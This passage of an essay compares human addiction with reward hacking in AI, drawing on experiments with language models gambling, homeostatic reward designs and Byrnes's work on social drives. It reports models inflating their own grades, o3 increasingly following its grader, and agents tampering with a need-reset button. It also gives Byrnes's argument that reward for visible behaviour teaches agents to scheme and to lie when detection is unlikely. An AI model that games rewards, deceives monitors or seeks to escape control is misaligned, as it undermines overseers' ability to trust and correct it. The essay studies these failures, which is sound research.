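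One possible explanation is the variety of training tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that training on more varied tasks, with the same amount of computing power, favors strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking.

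Suppose a model practices for 1,000 episodes spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 100 episodes of practice, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards could be useful in all 1,000. If the episodes are spread over 100 kinds of task instead, each trick gets only 10 episodes, while the habit could still be useful in all 1,000.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a simpler mathematical model, states the necessary assumptions. Thinking about the grader has to help on average, and what the model learns by doing so has to carry over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay describes its assumptions as possibly unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't improve a model's performance when it also thinks about the grader. A reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over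 between tasks, and it isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore also strengthen general abilities that designers want, and the framework can't be used to predict which will dominate until someone measures how useful each one is.

People spend their lives on far more varied tasks than these AI systems do, and few come to want activity in their dopamine neurons. But many students learn to write for the examiner. They may be the better comparison, because examiners, like the graders used in AI training, are easy to think about and appear in every course.

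Students also write about it, so a language model could have learned the behavior before any reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to separate the influence of imitation from that of reward, using an idea from population genetics. The method predicts how common a behavior will become from how common it was before reinforcement learning, when the model had learned only by imitation, and how much the reward favored it.

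If a habit appears in 1 percent of answers and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.1, it will appear in half of answers after about 48 rounds. If it starts in 1 answer in 10,000, it will take about 97 rounds. Under this model, imitating human text makes reward-seeking more common at the start, and reward determines whether it spreads. The o3 comparison fits this, because the earlier and later versions had learned from the same text before the run began but differed in how much reinforcement learning they'd had.

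### Language models at the slot machine

Gambling is a better test for a distinctively human failure, because people can become addicted to it even while losing money. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models $100 each to bet on a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the bet 30 percent of the time, so a player lost 10 percent of each bet on average. A model could stop at any time, and the best choice was to stop immediately.

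The models went bankrupt in 0 to 3 percent of games when every bet was $10, and in 5 to 72 percent, depending on the model, when they could bet anything from $5 to $100. After a loss, models that chose their own bets raised the share of their money at stake by 58 percent on average. With fixed bets, the share rose by 10 percent, only because $10 is a larger part of $90 than of $100.

Larger bets make bankruptcy more likely, so Lee and colleagues also limited how much the models could bet. Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 2 percent of games with a fixed stake of $70, 5 percent when it could choose a stake of up to $70 once and then had to keep it, and 85 percent when it could choose again every round. Nearly all of the increase came from the freedom to change the bet after losing. Part of the effect came from whether the model played at all, because in a similar comparison it placed a bet in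 only 56 of 100 fixed-stake games.

In a second game, the models chose between leaving and three investments that all lost money on average. They went bankrupt in about 19 percent of games normally and 36 percent when the prompt encouraged them to set their own target. With that prompt, they openly raised the target as they played in 25 to 37 percent of games, which almost never happened without it.

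These patterns match several signs that clinicians use to identify problem gambling, but Lee and colleagues say they aren't claiming that the models felt any craving. People without a gambling problem also chase losses. *Representation Without Control* (2026) summarizes work by the economist Alex Imas, who found that people take more risks after a loss on paper and fewer once they have handed over the money. The models' slot machine losses stayed on paper until the game ended, so an ordinary person might have chased them too.

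Lee and colleagues tested whether the models were just imitating gamblers by adding an example of a game with rising bets to the prompt. The example increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons, and they conclude that imitation explains little of the difference. This shows that the models weren't simply copying the example, but they had already read a great many stories about gamblers, so one more example might not have added much.

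Other work gives imitation a larger role. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 gambled while playing characters in different economic circumstances. The character greatly affected how long the model gambled. The emotions it described were often unrelated to its bets, and its beliefs changed only weakly in response to wins and losses. Experience greatly changes a person who is developing a gambling addiction, whereas GPT-4.1 mostly kept to the character it had been given.

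In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated the feelings produced by gains and losses asymmetrically, but chose between gambles almost as though gains and losses counted equally. On a scale where 1 means equal weight, their choices scored from 0.88 to about 1.59, mostly well below typical human values. This gap between reports and choices might look like wanting without liking, but it is the opposite of the gap in Fischman's cocaine users, whose choices revealed an attraction that was missing from their reports. The models could have learned the asymmetry in their reports from the way people write about losing.

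Lee and colleagues were able to change the bets of two of the models by altering their internal activity. They took the average difference in activity between rounds with unusually bold bets and rounds with unusually cautious ones. Adding this pattern raised the bets, and removing it lowered them. Adding a different pattern, which the researchers could use to predict risky betting, had no effect.

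This is a little like the laser in Nguyen and Berridge's rats, but Lee and colleagues built the pattern from the bets. It might therefore represent a taste for risk, a belief that the next spin will win, or a tendency to name larger numbers. In the model Gemma, patterns taken from one game shifted choices in another in seven of ten tests, one short of the target the team had set beforehand.

### Generic and human-style failures

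Ordinary learning from a flawed reward is enough to explain most of these results, since the agent did what its training rewarded. Human addiction has two further features. Desire for a drug can grow with exposure even when the drug's value stays the same, and a person may pursue something that does them no good by their own standards.

| Result in AI | What the agent gained | What would make it more like addiction |
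|---|---|---|
| The boat circles the lagoon | Points for every target | It keeps circling although it expects more points elsewhere |
| Models inflate their own grades | A higher reward | They give up something else they value to do so |
| Later versions of o3 follow the grader more | Probably a higher reward in training | The tendency keeps growing after it stops earning anything extra |
| Models gamble until they are bankrupt | Nothing on average | The urge to bet grows from game to game with the same odds and money |

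The o3 result comes closest to showing an urge that grows with exposure. But following the grader presumably earned more reward as training went on, so ordinary learning would produce the same trend. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) reports that, when choosing between a certain loss and a gamble that might avoid it, GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, which gambled more often than GPT-4. This apparent increase is across different models, though, and none of them had become more likely to gamble as a result of gambling more.

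There is also reason to expect that common training methods won't produce sensitization. Zhong's method compared 16 answers to the same prompt and strengthened those with above-average rewards. If all 16 got a 9, none was above average and the model learned nothing from them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also found, on a larger scale, that reward rose in proportion to how much it still varied between attempts. This rule predicted the gains across 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79. By contrast, Redish's drug surge adds value after every dose, even when the outcome is expected.

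The report also found that changes to the reward function accurately predicted how far training would suppress misbehavior. So a learned hack can shrink when programmers stop rewarding it, but a sensitized gain would remain after that correction.

The gambling result is the closest AI example of an agent pursuing something that does it no good. The models lost money on average, and telling them to maximize their final balance didn't narrow the gap between fixed and variable betting. Telling them to maximize *expected value* did narrow it, in every model that had a gap. This suggests that much of the problem was poor reasoning about odds, but explaining expected value to addicted gamblers rarely leads them to recover.

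It is also hard to identify a language model's own measure of value. The simulated dollars it gambled with weren't its reward, and playing didn't change what it had learned. Many language models learn which answers to give without storing a separate estimate of the reward each will bring, so there is no stored value to compare with their choices. Asking the models doesn't help much either, as GPT-4.1's account of its own gambling showed. For now, the comparison would be easier in a simpler agent with a readable value function.

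Nobody seems to have measured either feature in an AI system. Even Behzadan's Snake experiment, which was designed to produce addiction, used ordinary points as the drug. But few researchers have looked, so this is weak evidence that AI can't develop them. Researchers could test for this by training two copies of an agent on the same hack, stopping one once the hack was well established and giving the other ten times as much practice at the same reward. They would then train both on a corrected reward until they stopped cheating, and return them to the original setting. If the copy with more practice relapsed more, even though both now placed the same low value on the hack, it would have something much closer to a human craving.

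## Features of the brain's reward function that might limit hacking

The boat in CoastRunners earned as many points for its hundredth lap of the lagoon as for its first. For people, a second dinner is much less appealing than the first, other needs compete for attention, and cheating a friend often feels bad even if the friend will never find out. An agent with rewards like these might be less prone to reward hacking than the boat, although people have them and still overeat, take drugs and believe flattering things about themselves.

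### A reward that runs out

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines reward as progress toward a *set point*, the level at which the body tries to keep something such as its temperature or blood sugar. An animal's *drive* grows with its distance from the set point, and the reward for eating is how much eating reduces the drive.

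Suppose an agent has an energy level of 4 and a set point of 10, and its drive is the square of the distance between them. The drive starts at 6², or 36. A 3-unit portion of food raises the level to 7 and cuts the drive to 9, so the reward is 27. A second portion raises the level to 10 and cuts the drive to 0, so the reward is 9. A third takes the agent 3 units past its set point and raises the drive to 9 again, so the reward is −9.

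The agent's rewards always add up to its starting drive minus its final drive. An agent that starts with a drive of 36 can therefore never collect more than 36 in total reward. It can't increase its total by starving itself before a meal, because it loses as much reward by getting hungrier as it regains by eating. A boat with this kind of reward would gain nothing by continuing to circle the lagoon once it had hit enough targets.

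Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time, provided it discounts future reward. Without discounting, an agent could stay hungry for days and still earn the same total reward, as long as it ate in the end.

The reward also discourages gambling. From a level of 4, a certain 3 units of food earns a reward of 27, while an even chance of 6 units or nothing earns 18 on average. The reward seems to keep inexperienced agents out of danger too. In one simulation, 100,000 of them started 30 units from their set point and moved one unit at a time, and none got more than 61 units away over 1,500 steps. Each step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment, so the agents tended to turn back long before they reached an extreme. An agent that could do something drastic in a single step would not get these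 small punishments first.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of ways that neuroscience could make AI safer, discusses a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI, told to make paperclips, turns the whole world into them. It claims that an agent with homeostatic drives would get less and less reward from making more paperclips, which would probably prevent the catastrophe.

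Whether a set point limits hacking depends on which of the agent's rewards has one. An agent with a homeostatic need for electricity and an ordinary reward for paperclips would recharge when it had to, then go back to converting the planet into paperclips. To prevent this, the reward for paperclips would itself have to stop once the agent had enough of them.

In *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) propose limiting reward hacking with a design based on the opponent-process theory of addiction. If the agent repeats an action too often, the unpleasant aftereffects build up and outweigh the pleasant effects. Their example is an office worker who has a use for five paperclips and finds any more a nuisance. They have demonstrated the design only in simulations of the pleasure and displeasure that making paperclips would produce. They also accept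 that human rewards lead to addiction, which they attribute to people's preference for immediate gains.

Their design limits how fast the agent makes paperclips more than how many it makes in the end. Someone who eats a slice of pizza every two hours keeps getting hungry again, and an agent whose appetite for paperclips recovered overnight would start making them again every day. Even an agent with a fixed target of five paperclips would have a reason to guard them if someone might take them, much as Ring and Orseau's fully rewarded agent had a reason to protect its own code.

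### How people get past satiation

Dopamine neurons respond to food immediately, before the body has digested it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much good the food will do, and calculates reward from that estimate. Satiation, however, depends on what reaches the body.

They support this with an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead. Animals that got this water in their mouths soon switched to the yellow key, but those that got the same amount through a tube into the stomach never did. Whichever way the water was delivered, the point at which animals had had enough depended only on the total amount.

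This split between reward and satiation creates a loophole. Suppose the agent with an energy level of 4 finds a sweetener that tastes like 3 units of food but provides no energy. The agent's level stays at 4, so it earns 27 for every portion. It would earn 270 from ten portions, but could have earned at most 36 from real food.

Very palatable food is a milder problem. Keramati and Gutkin represent it by adding a fixed bonus that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 10, the rewards look like this:

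| Portion | Ordinary food | Very palatable food | Sweetener without energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27 | 37 | 27 |
| Second | 9 | 19 | 27 |
| Third | −9 | 1 | 27 |
| Fourth | −27 | −17 | 27 |

Palatable food makes the agent eat one portion too many, and then it stops. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, agents with access to such food settled above their set point. The model assumes that palatable food gives a bonus reward, which has some experimental support. For example, stimulating opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens makes animals eat more fatty food.

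The brain seems to check taste against a slower signal of how a drink affects the body. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which mice learned to prefer drinks that rehydrated them better. The experimenters traced a signal about the body's water balance from the hypothalamus to the dopamine neurons. An engineer could copy this by checking a fast, easily fooled sensor against a slower one that measures the real effect.

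Money is harder to fit into the theory. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that people set themselves financial goals, which then work like set points. But people can move these goals. Someone who wants $100,000 and gets it may decide she needs $200,000. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, she would lose as much reward by raising the goal as she would gain by reaching the new one. If her brain rewards the progress but doesn't subtract reward when she raises the goal, she can keep gaining reward indefinitely.

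Money can also meet almost any need, including future ones, so people can have good reason to want a great deal of it even if each of their needs has a limit. An AI could want computing power for the same reason.

### When the agent controls the gauge

An agent might also change the measurement of its needs without meeting them. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this with simple agents that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They got a reward for reaching the goal and a homeostatic reward for meeting three needs: seeing new views, picking something up and opening a door. The total drive from these needs started at 0.75, so the homeostatic reward could never total more than that. In some runs, the agents also had a button that reset all three needs to zero.

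Without the button, 71 of 80 agents learned the task, but only 2 did with it. In a second task, all 20 agents learned without the button and none did with it.

A reward maximizer would not have failed like this. Metoyer calculated that in every layout checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and also reaching the goal. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75, so the failing agents gave up about half the available reward.

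The agents didn't behave much like Olds's rats either. Their choices were close to random, and in some settings they pressed the button less often than chance. They picked up the key in most attempts but rarely opened the door. The most likely explanation is that pressing the button brought their needs close to zero, so they got almost no reward for picking up a key or opening a door and had little to guide them toward the goal. A more capable agent might find the goal anyway, but it would still have a reason to press the button.

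In one setting, 11 of 20 agents learned the task when they were rewarded only for reaching the goal. Adding the three needs raised this to all 20, but adding the button as well cut it to 1. A designer who can't protect a homeostatic signal from tampering might therefore do better to leave it out.

Penalizing the agents for each press solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. At 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 agents learned the task, and at 0.1 all 20 did, although more slowly than agents without the button. The penalty worked because it was subtracted from a part of the reward that the button couldn't reset. The designer also has to know that the button exists, which is harder in a computer system with many ways to alter a stored number.

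When their needs grew quickly, some agents without the button repeatedly picked up and dropped the key. This kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, and the agents lost more than a point of reward per attempt. The habit did not persist in the second task, and it disappeared when Metoyer changed one detail of the training method, so it may be due more to that method than to homeostatic rewards in general.

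### Many drives at once

The two unmet needs should have drawn those agents away from the key. An agent that is 6 units short of water and 2 units short of food gets a reward of 27 for 3 units of water but only 3 for 3 units of food. The longer it neglects a need, the more reward it gets for attending to it, so an agent that fixates on one reward forgoes more and more from its other needs.

Keramati and Gutkin add a stronger form of competition, in which one need reduces the reward for meeting another. They raise each distance from a set point to the power *n*, add the results, and take the *m*th root, with *n* greater than *m* and both greater than 1. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, an agent with a single need gets the same rewards as before. But if the agent is also thirsty, its first portion of food is worth less:

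| How short the agent is of water | Reward for the first portion of food |
|---|---|
| 0 units | 27 |
| 6 units | 13.8 |
| 12 units | 4.2 |

Experiments have found this kind of competition in animals. Hunger inhibits sexual behavior, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The idea that the brain combines needs with anything like this formula is still a hypothesis.

A designer could also give each need its own learner and let the learners compete to choose the next action. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zack Dulberg and colleagues in which this design made simulated agents more efficient in complex environments.

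Competition between drives protects an agent only if every drive has a limit. Half of Rossi and Stutz's rats gave up food or water for brain stimulation, even though they must have been getting hungrier or thirstier. In the worked example, an agent 6 units short of food can get a total reward of at most 36 by eating, so a reward that never runs out will eventually add up to more.

Drugs may also upset the competition by moving a set point. *Cocaine Addiction as a Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning Disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) proposes that cocaine quickly corrects a deviation in the user's internal state, while long use slowly shifts the set point. If the set point moved 6 units further away, a user who was 6 units short would be 12 short, and a dose worth 3 units would earn 63 points instead of 27. The earlier example of a falling set point had the problem that every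 dose added the same 10 points. Squaring the distance avoids this because a dose then earns more when the deficit is larger.

The shift would also make all other rewards less valuable. If the drug replaced water in the table, a meal worth 27 to someone with no need for the drug would be worth 4.2 to someone 12 units short of it. Competition between needs normally keeps any one of them in check, but here it would let the inflated need suppress the rest.

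The theory reproduces several features of cocaine addiction, including escalating use and relapse, and Keramati and colleagues confirmed some of its new predictions in rats. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* describes related evidence from rats that could take cocaine for either one or six hours a day. Researchers measured how much current the rats needed to find brain stimulation rewarding. In the six-hour rats, this threshold rose from session to session, starting before their cocaine use increased. In the one-hour rats, neither the threshold nor cocaine use rose. This fits the idea that heavy use weakens other rewards, but Robinson and Berridge would point out that most human users take cocaine in binges with breaks, a pattern that affects rats differently.

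Competing drives can restrain good behavior too. Yoshida and colleagues mention an experiment in which hunger made animals less helpful to others. A robot that treated kindness as one need among many might become less kind when its battery ran low. A designer would presumably want to exempt kindness from the competition, which would make the robot's reward function less like the brain's.

Language models can also struggle to keep several things in balance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, asked GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku to hold a level near a target while it drifted at random. At each step, the model chose how much to consume. Each unit consumed raised the level and earned the model a point. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the gap. Each model had 10 runs of 100 steps.

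Both models mostly succeeded with one level. With two independent levels, both sometimes drove one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps but finished with one level 227 units too high. In another, it kept increasing its consumption until one level was almost 11,000 units too high. In one step near the end of that run, it gained 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 in penalties.

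This isn't reward hacking, since the score was collapsing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier actions or defaulting to a general tendency to maximize. They don't report how often this happened, and newer models may do much better. The models only read about these rewards and were never trained on them, so the experiment can't show how an agent with homeostatic rewards of its own would behave. But it suggests that instructions to keep things in balance may not be enough.

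### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Social contact may also be a homeostatic need. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes work by Catherine Dulac's laboratory, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mouse rejoins others. Human social rewards are more complicated because they often depend on what a person believes about someone who isn't there.

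Byrnes explains how this could work through Thought Assessors, learned predictors that connect ideas to innate reactions. In his example from *Reward Function Design*, an innate circuit can detect a large spider in view and trigger alarm, but it can't detect when a person merely has reason to think that one is nearby.

A Thought Assessor starts with input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict the alarm. It keeps the connections that help and weakens the rest. Some of the useful neurons represent the idea of a spider, so that idea can eventually trigger the alarm by itself. Byrnes thinks this produces a real negative reward, even when no spider is in sight.

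An ordinary value function would not protect the person for long. At first, it might treat a hidden spider as bad because hidden spiders resemble visible ones. But if the reward function responds only to visible spiders, no negative reward follows and the fear fades. With a learning rate of 0.1, a value of −1 shrinks to about −0.12 after 20 uneventful encounters. The person could then avoid the negative reward by closing their eyes to spiders, as the cleaning robot did with mess.

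If the reward depends on what a person believes, they can't raise it just by closing their eyes. Hibbard's proposal to calculate reward from an agent's beliefs has the same advantage. But the Thought Assessor also learns from experience, so it must somehow avoid learning that hidden spiders are harmless. Byrnes suggests that the brain blocks some updates in the case of compassion for absent friends, and this might solve the spider problem too.

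Thought Assessors are still a hypothesis, but Marblestone points out that researchers have measured some things the theory requires. Dopamine neurons in young songbirds respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of an older bird's song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. A brain can therefore base reward on an internal comparison and change the rule depending on the situation. Researchers have also found circuits for laughter in rats by tickling them. Neither finding shows that a learned predictor connects abstract ideas such as friendship to innate rewards.

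### Why visible behavior may be the wrong thing to reward

Nearly all reward functions in AI research depend only on what an agent visibly does or on the state of the world. Byrnes calls these *behaviorist* rewards. He argues that they will eventually teach a capable agent to scheme, which means pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control.

He argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent gains 5 points from a lie and loses 20 if it gets caught. Lying raises its expected score whenever the chance of getting caught is below 25 percent, so it learns in training to lie in those situations and be honest in the others. Better monitoring makes those situations rarer but doesn't make the agent averse to lying. A person, however, can feel guilt without getting caught. If guilt subtracts 6 points for each lie, lying always results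 in a net loss.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with a deal offered by an all-powerful being called Omega. Omega will vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens and give Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea, and nobody will ever know. Byrnes says he would refuse, but he expects an AI trained on behaviorist rewards to learn to accept such deals. In his account, the deal would still have a consequence for him, because thinking about the aliens' suffering would be unpleasant.

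A reward that depends on an agent's thoughts needs something to detect them, and the agent can learn to get around the detector. People do this when they persuade themselves that a lie was only tact. If the guilt circuit misses a lie described that way, training will favor thinking of lies as tact. Byrnes's proposal therefore makes cheating harder but gives the agent a reason to deceive itself.

### Sympathy and imagined approval

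Byrnes thinks two social rewards strongly influence how people behave. *Sympathy Reward* makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant, whether a person sees it or only believes it is happening. *Approval Reward* makes approval from friends and admired people pleasant. Byrnes coined the names and proposed the circuits himself, but few would dispute that people have feelings like these.

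Sympathy can itself be hacked. If other people's suffering is unpleasant only when a person thinks about it, they can avoid the feeling by thinking about something else. An AI with the same reward might avoid finding out whether its work had hurt anyone. Byrnes also attributes compassion and spite to the same circuit, so a person who comes to see someone as an enemy may start to enjoy that person's suffering.

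Approval is even easier to get without earning it, because people can imagine it. Byrnes thinks they get a faint version of the reward whenever they picture how they would look to someone they admire, and that this feeling is what we call pride. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little of it when he puts on a pair, and a little more when he mocks a stranger in skinny jeans. Byrnes calls imagining approval in this way "an intense, almost-species-wide, nonstop addiction" and says he wouldn't be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day.

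Nobody has counted how often people stimulate their own reward systems, but Byrnes's figure of 10,000 times a day works out to about 625 times an hour over 16 waking hours, which is more often than Heath's patient B-19 pressed his button. If the figure is even roughly right, most people do this all day and still go to work.

One reason people still seek real approval, rather than only imagining it, may be that the imagined reward is weak. Another may be that people can't easily imagine approval for something they believe their friends would despise. To feel proud of his honesty, a person has to believe that he was honest. Imagined approval could therefore make people behave better when nobody is watching, an effect Byrnes hopes to reproduce in an AI.

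This safeguard fails when a person's belief about himself is false or when the people whose approval he wants admire bad behavior. He can believe he is kinder than he is, or find new friends who admire what his old ones condemned. The man in baggy jeans, for example, is rewarded for being unpleasant to a stranger. Similarly, an AI that wanted its users' approval could be proud of flattering them.

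In an online discussion, a reader asked Byrnes why people don't hack this reward by forming a group and admiring one another as much as possible. Byrnes replied that he doesn't fully understand human social instincts, but that friends do this to some extent and enjoy it. He gave two reasons why it doesn't go further.

One feature that might limit hacking is that approval is most rewarding when it comes from someone who seems important enough that dealing with them feels slightly risky. People start to take for granted a friend who admires them whatever they do, and they try to impress someone else. A second feature is that people who want different things can't all defer to one another. If one boy wants to talk about trains and another about dinosaurs, at least one of them has to give way.

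These are plausible reasons why mutual admiration doesn't take over people's lives, though Byrnes cites no measurements of either effect. They don't explain what stops a group from admiring its members for the wrong things, which many groups do. Both effects also depend on details that an engineer could easily leave out. A thousand copies of an AI agent would rarely disagree about what to talk about. If their programmers copied the human reward for approval, but not the way that reward fades when approval comes from a reliable admirer, the agents could keep praising one another's work indefinitely.

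The reader also suggested that evolution might have shaped the brain's learning methods to prevent the most harmful kinds of reward hacking. Byrnes knew of no examples of this and thought evolution could instead solve the problem by editing the reward function. Evolution had many generations to make those edits, while the environment mostly changed slowly. The reader asked what would happen if an AI's circumstances changed faster than its programmers could edit its rewards. Byrnes answered that he thought human social instincts were worth understanding but didn't yet have a plan for building a safe AI from them.

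## Inferring the brain's objectives, and whether the faults can be left out

An engineer who wants to give an AI human social instincts first has to find out what the human brain rewards, and nobody has a complete list. Several researchers have proposed ways to compile one, and they all want to keep some human motives and drop others. To do that, they need to separate what people value from what people merely feel driven to do. In addiction, the two can look the same in a person's behavior, and sometimes in brain recordings too.

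### What the proposals would copy

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) divides human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. For the first part, it uses Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

An AI would start with these systems as a rough guess about what people care about, then refine it by observing them. It would do its own thinking and could learn about human culture from books, films and the internet. A better first guess would let it learn from fewer examples, which matters because mistakes can be harmful. A household robot that knows cats are nutritious, but hasn't learned how families feel about them, might cook the family's cat. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*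 (2018) makes a similar case and suggests that people may also share some of these emotional systems with other vertebrates.

Sarma and Hay link the seeking system to dopamine and to regions connected with the ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens, known as the mesolimbic system. Including the seeking system in an AI's model of people could help, because an AI that expects people to chase things they don't enjoy is less likely to mistake chasing for enjoyment. Building it into the AI's own motivation could make the AI want things compulsively. Sarma and Hay seem to have both uses in mind, since they also imagine an AI built around "a core mammalian goal structure". They say that seeking enables the other six systems, so an engineer couldn't just delete it.

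*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024, revised 2025), by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault and colleagues, proposes, among other things, inferring the brain's reward functions and *loss functions*. A learning system tries to raise the score from a reward function and lower the score from a loss function. The best wiring and learning rules may depend on whether a system runs on neurons or chips, but an engineer can transfer an objective from one to the other. Mineault and colleagues would discard any of the brain's objectives that led to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy.

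They reject copying an admirable person whole. Even if everyone agreed to copy Gandhi, the copy might turn out differently, since identical twins can lead very different lives. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, Mineault writes that there is no need to "import brains wholesale". But he acknowledges that neuroscientists poorly understand many of the functions that matter most for safety, including how people balance competing rewards.

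In an essay in Asterisk, Marblestone argues for studying what he calls the brain's internal teachers, the circuits that tell the rest of the brain what to learn. He thinks AI developers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals. He proposes comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts, and emulating the brain's teaching methods without copying the brain exactly. This would probably take several very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

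Marblestone adds that a method that steers a human brain might not work on a superintelligence. If language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, he thinks Byrnes's theory of the brain won't be of much use for AI safety. He also suggests that addiction may be a failure of the brain's internal teaching, in which its evaluations get stuck or miscalibrated. An engineer who learned from this internal teaching would therefore need to know how it fails.

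Byrnes proposes a more specific plan in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. Researchers would find the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that give rise to human social and moral intuitions, edit them, and install the result in an AI. He would keep compassion and probably remove spite, rage, teenage rebellion and the lust for power. The designers wouldn't choose the AI's goals directly, but would trust them because they understood the process that produced them. Byrnes thinks researchers should also pursue the alternative, in which designers choose the goals, because nobody knows whether either approach will work.

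*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) adds a motive that isn't social at first. Byrnes thinks some people enjoy working things out so much that they come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He hopes an AI could develop the same pride. An AI that mainly wanted approval might learn only to seem honest, because that is what earns approval.

### Comparing trained networks with the brain

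One way to look for the brain's objectives is to train artificial networks on different tasks and see which network most resembles a brain. For example, researchers train a network to recognize objects, show the same pictures to the network and a monkey, and test how well the network's activity predicts the monkey's neural activity. If one training objective gives much better predictions than others, the monkey's visual system may have a similar objective.

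Neuroscientists have used this method to learn a lot about vision, hearing, language and movement, but it hasn't been good at identifying objectives. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by how closely they match brain data. Mineault and colleagues plotted its scores for nine sets of visual data and found that they had stayed about the same for six years. On other benchmarks, AI systems often reach the top within a few years. Networks that are better at classifying images have even become worse matches for the brain.

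Mineault and colleagues suggest that the networks may be too similar to one another or the scores too noisy. Small changes in how researchers calculate a score can change the rankings. The scores may also be poor at separating one objective from another. In one study, researchers used networks to predict how listeners' brains responded to podcasts. A network trained to predict the next word did as well as one trained to translate German into English, although the listeners spoke only English. Both tasks presumably taught the networks useful things about language, so accurate predictions didn't show that the listeners' brains were doing either task.

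The same problem could hide the difference between wanting and liking. Suppose a researcher trains one network to predict which pictures a cocaine user will reach for, and another to predict which ones the user will rate as pleasant. Both networks have to recognize pipes, powder and faces, so both might match the user's visual cortex equally well. The researcher could mistake the first network's objective for the user's values.

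A better test would use pictures that produce different outputs from the two networks, such as one of a pipe that the user reaches for but dislikes. Mineault and colleagues recommend designing benchmarks to distinguish between models in this way, and checking the results by stimulating or silencing neurons. Researchers have already combined trained networks with such experiments in flies, helped by a complete wiring diagram of the fly's brain.

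### Inferring preferences from choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. People make mistakes, so researchers usually assume that a person chooses better options more often, but not always. In the standard model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. If someone takes a drug with probability P and otherwise does something worth 0, the drug's value is

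value = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose a user takes the drug 90 percent of the time near a cue, such as the corner where a dealer used to stand, and 55 percent of the time elsewhere. In the model, the drug's value is ln 9, or about 2.2, near the cue and about 0.2 away from it. If the researcher ignores the setting and pools equal numbers of choices from both, the overall rate of use is 72.5 percent and the inferred value is about 1.0, which matches neither setting.

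These numbers describe the user's choices accurately, but they don't show what the drug is worth to the user. Each of the following accounts predicts exactly the same choices:

| What the researcher assumes | Value of the drug to the user | What the setting adds to its pull |
|---|---|---|
| The user's real preferences change with the setting | 2.2 near the cue, 0.2 elsewhere | Nothing |
| The cue adds an urge | 0.2 | 2.0 near the cue |
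| Something holds the user back away from the cue | 2.2 | −2.0 elsewhere |
| The user always has an urge, which is stronger near the cue | −1 | 3.2 near the cue, 1.2 elsewhere |

A helpful AI would fetch the drug if it believed the third account and help the user avoid it if it believed the fourth. Watching 10,000 more choices of the same kind would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't favor any account. If the AI believed the first account and its job was to satisfy the user's preferences as much as possible, it might even lead the user to the cue, because the drug seems to be worth more there.

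Other behavior could help. The user might take a longer route home to avoid the corner, which suggests that the urge isn't what they really want. But the researcher still has to decide that a choice made at a distance is better evidence of the user's values than a choice made on the corner. Most people would agree, but that is a judgment about which choices to trust, and the researcher can't settle it from the choices themselves.

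### Why more behavior isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behavior. The planner includes all the person's intelligence, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, π, and has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

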